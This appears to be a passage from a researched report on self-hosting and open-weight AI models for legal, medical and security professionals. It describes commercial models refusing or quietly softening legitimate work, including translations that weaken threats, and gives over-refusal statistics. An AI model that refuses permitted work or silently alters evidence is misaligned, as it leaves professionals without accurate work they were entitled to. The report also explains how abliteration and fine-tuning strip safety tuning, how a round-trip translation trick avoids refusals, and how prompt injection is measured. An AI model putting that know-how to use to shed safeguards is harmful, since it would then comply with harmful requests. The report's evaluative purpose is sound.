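Police can seize the equipment, too. In Heppner's case the FBI got the documents from his home, and they would have been just as easy to find if he had written them with a local model. Full-disk encryption helps if the machine is off and the owner cannot be made to unlock it. A firm that holds the material itself usually learns of a search or subpoena and can object, a chance it may not get if the demand goes to a vendor. Heppner's lawyers listed the documents as privileged, and the prosecutors agreed not to inspect them until the judge had ruled.

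Fine-tuning can leak confidential data in a less obvious way, because a model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them word for word. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed this in 2021 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text, picked 1,800 samples that looked memorised and confirmed that more than 600 came from the training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document.

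GPT-2 learned from public web pages, so little of what it memorised was secret. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its clients' files risks exposing far more confidential information. Lawyers often have to keep colleagues away from a matter because of a conflict of interest, and a model trained on every file could reveal confidential details to those colleagues. Deleting the original file doesn't remove what the model has memorised. It is usually safer not to fine-tune on the files and to have the software look up documents when someone asks a question, since it can then check whether that person is allowed to see them. If a firm does fine-tune on confidential records, it should guard the resulting weights as closely as the records.

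A firm that uses a vendor has to worry about the vendor's staff, changing terms and other people's lawsuits, while a firm that runs the model on its own server has to worry about its own mistakes and employees. An organisation that already protects sensitive files well has most of what it needs to protect a model, so self-hosting is probably safer for it. A clinic with poor password security is likely to be better off with a business contract under which the vendor keeps none of its data. The Hugging Face team had professional security staff to keep an attacker's stolen credentials in-house.

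### Options between the two

Most organisations don't have to choose between a consumer chatbot and a server in the basement.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who stores the text | Main remaining worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard business API | Vendor | Vendor, up to 30 days at OpenAI | Review of flagged text, court orders |
| Zero data retention | Vendor | Nobody, with exceptions | Uncovered features and models |
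| Customer-held monitoring data | Vendor or cloud company | Customer | The vendor's systems still read the text |
| Closed model in a private cloud | Cloud company | Depends on the model | Cloud staff, changing terms |
| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Customer | Customer | The owner of the machine |
| The same, with hardware isolation | Customer | Customer | Flaws in the chips |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | Customer | Customer | Price, dependence on the vendor |
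| Open-weight model on the customer's premises | Customer | Customer | The customer's own security |

A private cloud suits many firms that already keep their files with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, because no new company receives the data. The retention rules vary by model. On Bedrock, AWS offers a setting under which it stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer, but this setting blocks any model that requires retention. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company stores all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what classifiers flag. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero retention on those models until 31 December 2026. AWS keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models, and makes no exception to storing nothing for the open-weight gpt-oss. A firm that trusts AWS can therefore get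 much of the privacy of an open-weight model without buying a server.

Hardware isolation, also called confidential computing, is meant to reduce that trust. The processor encrypts the memory a program is using so that the machine's owner can't read it. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. In principle, a hospital can then rent a powerful machine without letting its owner see patients' records. But this protection depends on the chip's security. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server attaches equipment costing less than $1,000 to its memory and extracts the secret keys. A remote hacker can't do this, but a technician in the data centre could, and hardware isolation is supposed to protect against technicians too.

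A few vendors will install a closed model on the customer's premises. Google sells Gemini this way, on machines that the customer can disconnect from the internet. This comes closest to combining a leading model with the privacy of self-hosting, and may be ideal for an intelligence agency or a large bank. But the customer can't inspect or alter the weights and still depends on Google for updates, and almost no other kind of customer can afford it.

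A small practice may be too small to get the special contracts and too short of staff to run a server well, but it can still run a modest model on one encrypted laptop that accepts no outside connections. This avoids the risks of an exposed server and of an administrator reading the conversations. The solicitor then has to remember to delete old conversations and avoid losing the laptop.

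## How often do commercial systems refuse legitimate professional work?

Even if a solicitor's contract protects clients' confidences, a commercial model may still refuse the work, as happened to Hugging Face's security team in July. Several research groups have measured how often this happens, mostly by sending models hundreds of legitimate requests that look dangerous and counting the refusals. Models refused anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the requests, depending on the model and the subject.

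### Refusals, blocks, switches and softened answers

In an open refusal, the model itself writes that it can't help. Safety tuning causes these refusals. Because a model's output is somewhat random, asking again occasionally works.

A classifier block comes from a separate model that stops the request or the answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 audit of moderation, distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals by how the system responds. It treats error messages, and identical stock replies to quite different questions, as signs of a filter, and more varied replies as signs of the model's own training. Self-hosting removes the vendor's filter but leaves the model's training in place.

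Some vendors send flagged requests to a weaker model, so the user still gets a reply, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic describes such a fallback for Fable 5, with the older Opus 4.8 answering instead. But in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) logged 1,945 refusals through Anthropic's API and found no sign of the fallback in any of them. Most of the blocked replies they examined were empty.

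Finally, a model may complete the task but make the result milder, vaguer or shorter than the original material without notifying the user.

Softening is the most dangerous of these in evidence work. A lawyer who gets a refusal knows that the job isn't done and can find a human translator. But if a model translates a text message saying "I'll cut your throat" as "I'll make you regret this", a lawyer who can't read the original has no way to notice, and the entire case may depend on that threat. A transcript that leaves out a slur could likewise remove the evidence that an assault was a hate crime.

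### Tests of softening

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested how GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI has since replaced, handles sensitive language. They took 23,347 sentences from the web that contained slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions, and asked the model to paraphrase each one three times, with no instructions about tone. It openly refused 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-step scale from polite to taboo, without knowing which was which. Of the taboo sentences, 15.6% stayed taboo when paraphrased, and about half were softened to informal.

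Counting refusals would have made this model look nearly perfect. Part of the drop comes from the scale itself, since a sentence at the top level can only stay there or fall. But derogatory sentences could move either way, and 59% of them moved down while about 3% moved up. Paraphrasing invites new wording more than translation does, so these figures are a good reason to check a translation tool, but they don't reliably predict how often it will fail.

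In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. The task is close to transcription because it has exactly one right answer. Refusal rates were between 1.2% and 3.9%. In some refusals, the model appeared to comply but substituted other text, removed parts or stopped early.

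*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) includes harmless science questions whose answers should contain numbers, such as a temperature or a volume. ChatGPT gave inadequate answers to more than half of them. Its pictures were often correct while the accompanying text lacked the details, which suggests that something removed them after the model wrote the text.

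Developers can also deliberately soften a system's answers. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes a system that rewrites answers until they pass a content filter. In a sample of 37 substantive rewrites, the average length fell from 382 words to 248, and the system removed or generalised the details that had triggered the filter. That may be fine for a chatbot for teenagers, but an investigator could need those details.

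*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found that models asked about restricted books mostly adjusted their warnings and caveats instead of refusing. Visible hedging does less harm than refusal because a reader can skip a warning.

### Security

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used 2,390 requests from a contest in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail. The rate varied a great deal by task:

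| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Requests that said the work was authorised were also refused more often than those that did not (21.8% against 11.6%). Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when the task was sensitive, but the statement itself also seems to have raised refusals, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed it from the same requests. Attackers often claim to be authorised, so a model may well learn to treat the claim as a warning sign. Verified access avoids this problem by checking documents outside the conversation.

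The three models in this study date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. The pattern by task is probably more durable. The researchers attribute the zero refusal rate for logs to the low overlap between log requests and the language of attacks. Hugging Face's experience was different, but its log was full of the attacker's own commands.

The evidence for 2026 is mostly complaints. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, describes inconsistent answers and limits that change almost daily, even inside the programmes that relax safeguards for approved users. An unnamed researcher at a phone-component maker calls Anthropic's tools almost useless for security work outside the company's programme. These accounts are believable, but they probably overrepresent problems because people who have none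 rarely talk to reporters about it.

### Medicine and biology

The highest refusal rates come from medicine. In July 2026, Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5, GPT-5 and two older Claude models on eight sets of medical questions. Fable refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, and 20% in PubMedQA, which covers research abstracts. On RareBench, where the model suggests rare diseases based on a patient's symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text-only set.

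Difficulty doesn't explain these refusals. All three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable failed to get right, and when Fable did answer, it was usually the most accurate of the four. Its RareBench refusals were concentrated in inherited metabolic diseases of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, which have little to do with biological weapons. Rewording the prompt helped little. Fable still refused 91% of the cases it had refused before when given a plainer prompt that no longer mentioned a clinical role.

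Sending exam questions one at a time doesn't reproduce a doctor's working day. Anthropic reports that its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for biochemistry questions could still be higher, since most users don't ask about biochemistry.

The figures are also out of date. On 7 August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring some work in areas such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). If the cut applied evenly, refusals would fall to under 3% on MedQA and to about 15% on RareBench. There seems to be no published repeat of the test, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the cut applied evenly.

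The best comparison between models comes from biological research. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. The versions apply the same kind of task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a risky germ and a potential weapon. One harmless version asks for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. The researchers sent every prompt to each of 19 models five times.

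Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless versions of the prompts, and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Opus 4.6, the previous Claude version, refused 33.3%. Both Opus versions refused all of the most dangerous prompts, so the newer model turned away many more legitimate researchers without blocking any more of those prompts.

### Law, violence and hate speech

No published study appears to give a comparable figure for any leading commercial system in legal work. The closest evidence comes from small open-weight models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four of them, unmodified, on a single graphics card, as a court worried about confidentiality might run them. The models had to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, in English, French and German.

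Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of prompts in any language. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% in English, and 69% when the prompt began by saying that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. As in the security contest, an honest statement of the user's role made refusal more likely. Guides to using AI often advise people to state their role, so a lawyer who follows that advice could be refused more often than one who doesn't.

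Models have also refused material in research on violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models on university servers to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They report that the models' guardrails caused "substantial narrative erasure", because passages a model refuses to process are left out of the findings. If those passages are the most violent ones, the study will understate the violence.

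Content moderators routinely work with abusive text. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hate speech politely while keeping its meaning. The models refused or added a lecture in roughly 3% to 32% of cases, more often when the abuse concerned nationality, religion or politics. Translating the English text into Chinese, rewriting it in Chinese and translating it back cut the refusal rate from 11.8% to 1.1%. This method is useful for moderation but unsuitable for evidence, because each extra translation can change the wording. A specialised translation model may be a better choice for evidence in a foreign language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that one such model had a lower refusal rate than Llama 3 when translating abusive text in every language tested.

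Extremism research and child-abuse investigations seem to have no published rates at all.

### Do unmodified open-weight models refuse less?

Often they do, but the choice of model matters more than whether its weights are public.

| Task | Commercial systems | Unmodified open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Security contest | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% | Llama 3.3 6.6% |
| Harmless protein design | Claude Opus 4.7 76.6%, GPT-5.5 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.8%, Amazon Nova Pro 0% | Kimi K2.6 91.5%, Qwen3 Next 2.6%, GLM-5 0.4%, DeepSeek V3.2 0% |
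| Rewriting hate speech (hardest of three sets) | GPT-3.5 19.4% | Mixtral 32.5%, Mistral 26.4% |
| Medical exam questions | Fable 5 17.4%, GPT-5 0% | No data |
| Swiss criminal judgments, in English, no role stated | No data | Llama 3.1 18.8%, Qwen 3 0.2% |

In the test, GLM-5 refused protein research requests far less often than Claude did, but barely less often than Gemini. Kimi K2.6 refused them more often than any commercial system tested. Moonshot has since released newer Kimi models, which the test did not cover.

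The table compares the responses users receive, which can depend on filters around the model as well as the model itself. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of Claude's refusals gave a safety policy as the reason, and they suspect that much of the refusing happens in Anthropic's service rather than in the model's weights. They also used online services to reach the open-weight models, so a host's filter could have affected those rates too, and a self-hosted copy might refuse less.

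Some models that rarely refuse legitimate work also rarely refuse harmful requests. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 plainly harmful prompts and sent each one to the models five times. DeepSeek V3.2 refused one of the 75 requests, GLM-5 refused 55, and Kimi K2.6 and every Claude model tested refused all of them. A low refusal rate on harmless work therefore doesn't show that a model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones, though this may not matter to a hospital whose staff never make harmful requests.

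These results also weaken the case for altering a model's weights to remove refusals. If GLM-5 refuses 0.4% of harmless protein work as released, altering its weights can't lower that rate much. The court that struggled with Llama 3.1 could switch to Qwen 3 instead.

### An illustration: one false alarm in a hundred

A low error rate can still cause trouble in a large job. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 100 harmless items, and a security team submits a log the size of Hugging Face's, one event at a time:

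17,000 × 0.01 = 170 blocked events

A person could read those in under three hours, at a minute each. But a team would more likely send the events in batches, so that the model can relate them to each other. If each batch holds 50 events and one false alarm blocks the whole batch, the chance that a batch gets through is 0.99^50, or about 61%. About 134 of the 340 batches would fail, blocking about 6,700 events.

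Wrongful refusals are more likely when the work involves real attack material, because a classifier's error rate depends on what people send it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that a range of defences wrongly refused ambiguous safe prompts more often than ordinary safe ones. An intruder's commands are even harder to handle, because they are genuine attack material. Avoiding a few alarming words may not help. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals fairly well from the overall meaning of a request, but hardly better than chance from its attack vocabulary and any claim of authorisation.

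Suppose now that a tenth of the events in the log contain attack commands and the classifier blocks 30% of those, close to the rate for requests with attack vocabulary in the student contest. If the events were sent one at a time, the classifier would block about 510 of the attack events and 153 of the others. More than three-quarters of the blocked events would then be ones that describe the attack.

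### What vendors have changed, and what remains unmeasured

Anthropic accepted that the stricter classifier it gave Fable 5 in July would catch some harmless requests. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique that had prompted the US export controls "in over 99% of cases". A security team would also want to know how many defenders the classifier blocks, which that figure doesn't measure.

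The company then loosened Fable's biology safeguards in August. In September it said that its latest models had stronger safeguards against biological research that could also help make weapons, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that GPT-5 would refuse fewer requests than earlier models, and Dai and colleagues found that it refused fewer than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic they tracked. They also found unannounced changes, including a sharp rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of text about Israel in August 2025.

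A refusal rate for a commercial system can go out of date overnight. A self-hosted model keeps the same weights until its owner replaces them, so a firm can test one on its own kind of work and rely on the result for longer.

Vendors can count how often their classifiers block requests, but they can't easily tell how many of the blocked users had a good reason, and they don't appear to publish rates by profession. Outside researchers have mostly tested models on exam questions, contest prompts and public documents. Nobody seems to have given the same real case files to current commercial systems and open-weight models, or checked how faithfully either group translates threats and transcribes abuse.

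A law firm could fill part of this gap for itself in a day or two by running a few dozen public criminal judgments through each system it is considering, counting the refusals and blank replies, and asking a bilingual colleague to compare the translated threats and insults with the originals.

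## What removing safety tuning does to a model

A firm that finds every model it tries refuses too much may consider a copy whose refusals someone has removed. Researchers found in 2026 that such copies also differed from the originals in other ways, including more optimistic judgements and a greater tendency to repeat common falsehoods, although the people who share them usually present the missing refusals as the only change. A firm can also accidentally weaken a model's safety tuning by training it on the firm's own harmless documents.

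### Why refusals are easy to remove

A model learns most of what it knows before safety tuning begins. Safety tuning leaves most of that knowledge in place, so someone who removes it doesn't have to teach the model anything new.

The tuning is also shallow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), safety tuning usually affects almost entirely the first few tokens of a model's output. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" tends to continue as a refusal, but if it opens another way, the tuning does little to stop the model from answering.

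*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers switched off neurons that were critical for a model's reasoning. Its reasoning became much worse, but its refusals hardly changed. This suggests that the refusals had not depended much on reasoning about the request.

Abliteration permanently suppresses a pattern in a model's internal activity that is linked to refusing requests. This activity is a long list of numbers at any moment, and researchers can look for patterns in it, called directions, that go with particular behaviours. The method comes from a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction largely controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones.

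Later work has complicated this finding. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. *Minionese* (2026) describes research that separated refusing a request from recognising it as harmful. A model tricked into answering may still represent the request internally as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the question is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, but they shared a common core. Because of this overlap, stopping a model from declining violent material might also make it less likely to point out when a question can't be answered from the facts supplied. Professionals may want the first change but not the second, so this side effect is worth testing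 for.

### More optimistic bets on the same evidence

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), Fafuła, an independent researcher, looked for side effects in a task unrelated to refusals. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, and the models played its research director. They read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate, then bet on whether a share would rise or fall.

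The experiment used Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original form and in a version that the same outside developer had abliterated. Every version received exactly the same prompt, which Fafuła had frozen in advance along with three predictions. Each one judged 60 companies over 18 weeks, five times per case:

60 × 18 × 5 = 5,400 decisions per version, or 21,600 in total

Whether a share price rises or falls in a given week is nearly random, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model shows a difference in inclination rather than skill. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

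The altered Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. The market rose during most of the period, but both versions of each model were given the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. Betting on a rise more often did not improve either model's investment results.

The models also had to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Abliteration raised Qwen's average by 0.109 and lowered Gemma's by 0.008. Fafuła emphasises that the shifts go in opposite directions, but Gemma's average barely changed. The share of Gemma's answers with a stated confidence of 0.60 or below did grow, from 16% to 30%. In practice, nobody could have known in advance which way a model's confidence would move, or how far.

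Each decision included a sentence arguing against that decision. In these sentences, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen after safety tuning was removed. Although the wording became more assured, all four versions were about equally consistent when they judged the same case again.

The study confirmed only the prediction about optimism. It found no meaningful sign of the predicted change in very low confidence scores, and Fafuła settled the list of uncertainty words after the run, so the result on those words is exploratory. The study covers only one task, in Polish, with one developer's altered models, so it can't show whether an abliterated model would be too hopeful about a tumour. But the optimism result is hard to dismiss as chance, because it appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks for each model family.

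Fafuła also found that the altered Gemma had an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, and had to repeat that part of the experiment. A firm that downloads an altered copy could get a similar fault and mistake it for a flaw in the model. Casper and colleagues also warn that when many people handle a model, it is easier for one of them to add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor that stays hidden until something triggers it.

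### What happened to a court's model

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has good reason to want fewer refusals, because its staff use models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal cases include detailed accounts of sexual violence. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built 5,200 test prompts from 100 of the most disturbing extracts in the court's public rulings, then compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 before and after abliteration.

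| Measure | Original | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the court's material | 6.8% | 0% |
| Unrequested warnings on the court's material | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| TruthfulQA score | 71.5 | 64.4 |
| Success of harmful requests (HarmBench) | 14.5% | 55.5% |

Abliteration did what the court needed and barely changed translation quality. The main drawback for an honest user is a 7.1-point drop on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw fluent but false answers from models. A lawyer translating a ruling would have no reason to notice the drop, but it could matter if the same model later answered questions about medicine or history.

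The rise in harmful answers matters less when a court uses such a model than when criminals do. The size of the rise also depends on who altered the model. A publicly available abliterated version of the same Llama model complied with 82.5% of the harmful requests. The label "abliterated" is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular copy has changed.

Abliteration's one clear benefit besides removing refusals was more candid summaries. An AI judge found that 12.3% of the original model's summaries softened or omitted sensitive details, compared with 3.7% after abliteration. AI judges often disagreed about what counted as softening, but the researchers also read examples and found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence. For someone summarising evidence, this is a better argument for abliteration than the lack of refusals, because omissions are harder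 to notice than refusals.

### Other side effects, known and unknown

Abliteration usually preserves a model's general ability, but not always. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), one altered model lost 18.8 percentage points on a school mathematics test. Some side effects may be desirable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing refusal made five models better at detecting when researchers had interfered with their internal activity.

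Some users hope that a model without refusals will also flatter them less. There seems to be no published test of this, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) trained unaltered models to be more or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user whether or not the user is right), and their refusals did not change predictably. We therefore can't use how often a model refuses to predict how readily it will contradict a doctor's mistaken diagnosis.

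The effect of removing safety tuning on a model's resistance to planted instructions is also unknown. Outsiders hide these commands in web pages or emails, hoping an AI agent will obey them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 such attacks from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and tried them on five commercial models. Four never obeyed any of them, and the smallest at least partly obeyed eight. The stronger models resisted by refusing or by pointing out the planted text, so removing a model's refusals could plausibly remove some of its protection.

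Refusals may not be the main protection, though. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compared the open-weight GLM-5 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both unaltered, and found that they followed planted content about equally often (12.9% and 12.0% of the time). When they resisted, they nearly always appealed to the source that the task had told them to trust. Abliteration might not change that behavior. Until someone tests this, a firm would be unwise to let an abliterated model read strangers' emails and also send replies or change files.

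### Blunt answers can be less candid

People often want an "uncensored" model because they are tired of warnings and hedging. A clinician who asks whether a patient can safely take two drugs together might prefer "yes" to three paragraphs advising a visit to a doctor. Some hedging is useless, but some carries information. If poor kidney function makes the combination risky, "Probably, but check her kidney function first" is a more candid answer than "yes".

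A model is overconfident if it sounds more certain than its accuracy justifies. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that overconfidence is especially dangerous in medicine, where histories are often incomplete and signs ambiguous. A doctor who has learned to check a model's answers more closely when it hedges will do so less often if the hedges disappear, even if the model is wrong just as often. In Fafuła's experiment, the altered Qwen used fewer than half as many hedging words and stated higher confidence, with no gain in skill.

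Optimism poses a similar problem for an analyst. If Gemma's 12-point shift carried over to credit checks, the altered model would give about 12 more favourable verdicts per 100 companies than the original would on the same files. No single verdict would reveal the shift, so the analyst would have to run both versions on the same cases to find it.

Giving a model better evidence probably helps more than removing its safety tuning. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models and counted answers that were wrong, clinically risky and given with at least 80% confidence. Giving the models curated evidence reduced these answers more than anything else the researchers tried. A clinic could do the same by including its treatment guidelines with each question it asks an unaltered model.

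### Losing safety tuning by accident

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on old consultations to match its house style might find that the model now answers requests it used to refuse. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that as few as 100 harmless examples can seriously damage a model's safety tuning. Because the examples are harmless, screening the training data for harmful text doesn't help.

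One explanation is that new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes another theory, that models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned from their original training text.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on different kinds of harmless data. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused fewer harmful requests than before. The researchers, who work for a company that publishes software for repairing such losses, averaged refusals over seven tests. They tried medical and legal data on two of the models:

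| Model | Refusals before | After medical training | After legal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.3% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 78.1% | 62.4% | 42.2% |

The size of the loss was hard to predict. Training on school mathematics never led to a loss of more than 5.6 points, while training on computer code led to a loss of 64.5 points in one model and only 0.3 in another. Results also depended heavily on the test. After medical training, the larger Llama model refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard test and 22.1% in another, so a hospital that ran only the first test would have thought its model was safe.

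Losing safety tuning can matter to a hospital or bank even if its staff never ask how to build a bomb. After Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusals of general harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to draw out discriminatory lending decisions, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

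The original model was already unfit for this job because two-thirds of its answers had the same fault. Fine-tuning made the problem worse, and the general safety test showed little sign of it before or after. A bank would have found it only by testing directly for discrimination.

How much medical training affects a model's safety depends on the details of that training. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One medical version, UltraMedical, did so for 61.2%, but another did so for only 4.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that medical training can make unsafe answers more specific and confident, and so more dangerous to anyone who follows them.

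Other comparisons disagree about how medical training generally affects safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses Japanese conversations, it lowered the safety scores of two Qwen3 models. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that only half were safer, no better than chance. It also found that UltraMedical models were safer than the originals, the opposite of Li's result. The two studies set different tasks, and a model that handles instructions for a care robot well may still answer questions about poison.

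In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) found much smaller losses. After two small safety-tuned models were trained on healthcare, legal or financial data, the share of harmful requests they answered rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Truthfulness declined more, mainly in Google's Gemma 2, which lost 10–13% of its TruthfulQA score after healthcare or finance training. The other model, a small Llama, lost 4–6% after healthcare training but improved slightly after legal or finance training.

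An earlier version of Paramkusham's study reported that the Llama model answered 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The real figure was about 10%. The scoring program detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and it missed every refusal the model wrote with a curly one. A firm that writes its own test could easily make the same mistake, so someone should read a sample of the answers.

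### Milder choices

The simplest alternative to abliteration is to use a different model. The unaltered Qwen3, which had rarely refused in the earlier test on Swiss judgments, never refused or added a warning in the Supreme Court test. Wuhrmann and colleagues recommend abliteration for criminal-law work, but their results suggest that switching models is the better first step for any court free to do so.

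Clear instructions can also reduce refusals and warnings. One sentence telling Llama 3.3 that it was an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved its refusals on a sample of difficult prompts. A longer instruction that expressly permitted explicit material removed most of the warnings but reduced refusals less. In the earlier test, however, mentioning a supreme court made an older Llama model refuse far more often, so trying several wordings is worthwhile.

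Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss also refused more often when the instruction was in the same language as the disturbing text. A clerk translating a German ruling into French may therefore get fewer refusals by writing the request in French.

If instructions aren't enough, a firm can fine-tune an unaltered model for one narrow task, such as summarising witness statements in a fixed format. This carries the risk of accidental loss, and the developer's published safety results no longer apply. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that an evaluation of the original model does not carry over to modified copies. The firm needs to run the same tests before and after training:

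- **Sensitive but legitimate work.** Staff count refusals and check whether the model softens or omits details.
- **Harmful requests.** These should include at least two general tests and some prompts specific to the profession, such as discriminatory lending.
- **Past cases with known outcomes.** If the model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and only 35 are right, its real accuracy is 70%.
- **Planted instructions.** The firm needs this test if the model will read outsiders' documents and can act on them.
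- **Output format.** Other software may depend on it.

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* describes a large apparent loss of safety caused by a format error. After researchers trained Llama 3.1 on 1,920 examples of clinical safety assessments, violations rose by 13 to 38 percentage points. The model's clinical reasoning was intact, but it had stopped writing its assessments in a form the rest of the system could read. Training on another 400 examples fixed this. Even before the fix, a separate program that checked the model's output against fixed rules had kept violations close to zero. A hospital can add such a check to any model.

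Abliteration is easiest to defend when the original model won't do the job, the firm can't switch to another model, and a person can check each result against its source. The Swiss court nearly meets these conditions, because its clerks know the languages they translate between and would notice a threat the model had invented or left out. A doctor who asks an abliterated model for a prognosis has no source text to check it against.

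## Can professionals rely on an open-weight model and answer for its work?

The Swiss court's clerks can accept a fairly weak model because they check each translation against the original, but every mistake still takes them time to fix. Other professionals need to know how much worse an open-weight model is than a commercial one at their own work, and who is liable if a mistake gets through.

### The gap between the best models

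Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three to eight months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. Its *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three months in an estimate from October 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

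The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found larger gaps. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released in June, as about equal to GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But according to the article, private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open-weight models through hosting companies whose software has bugs. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled.

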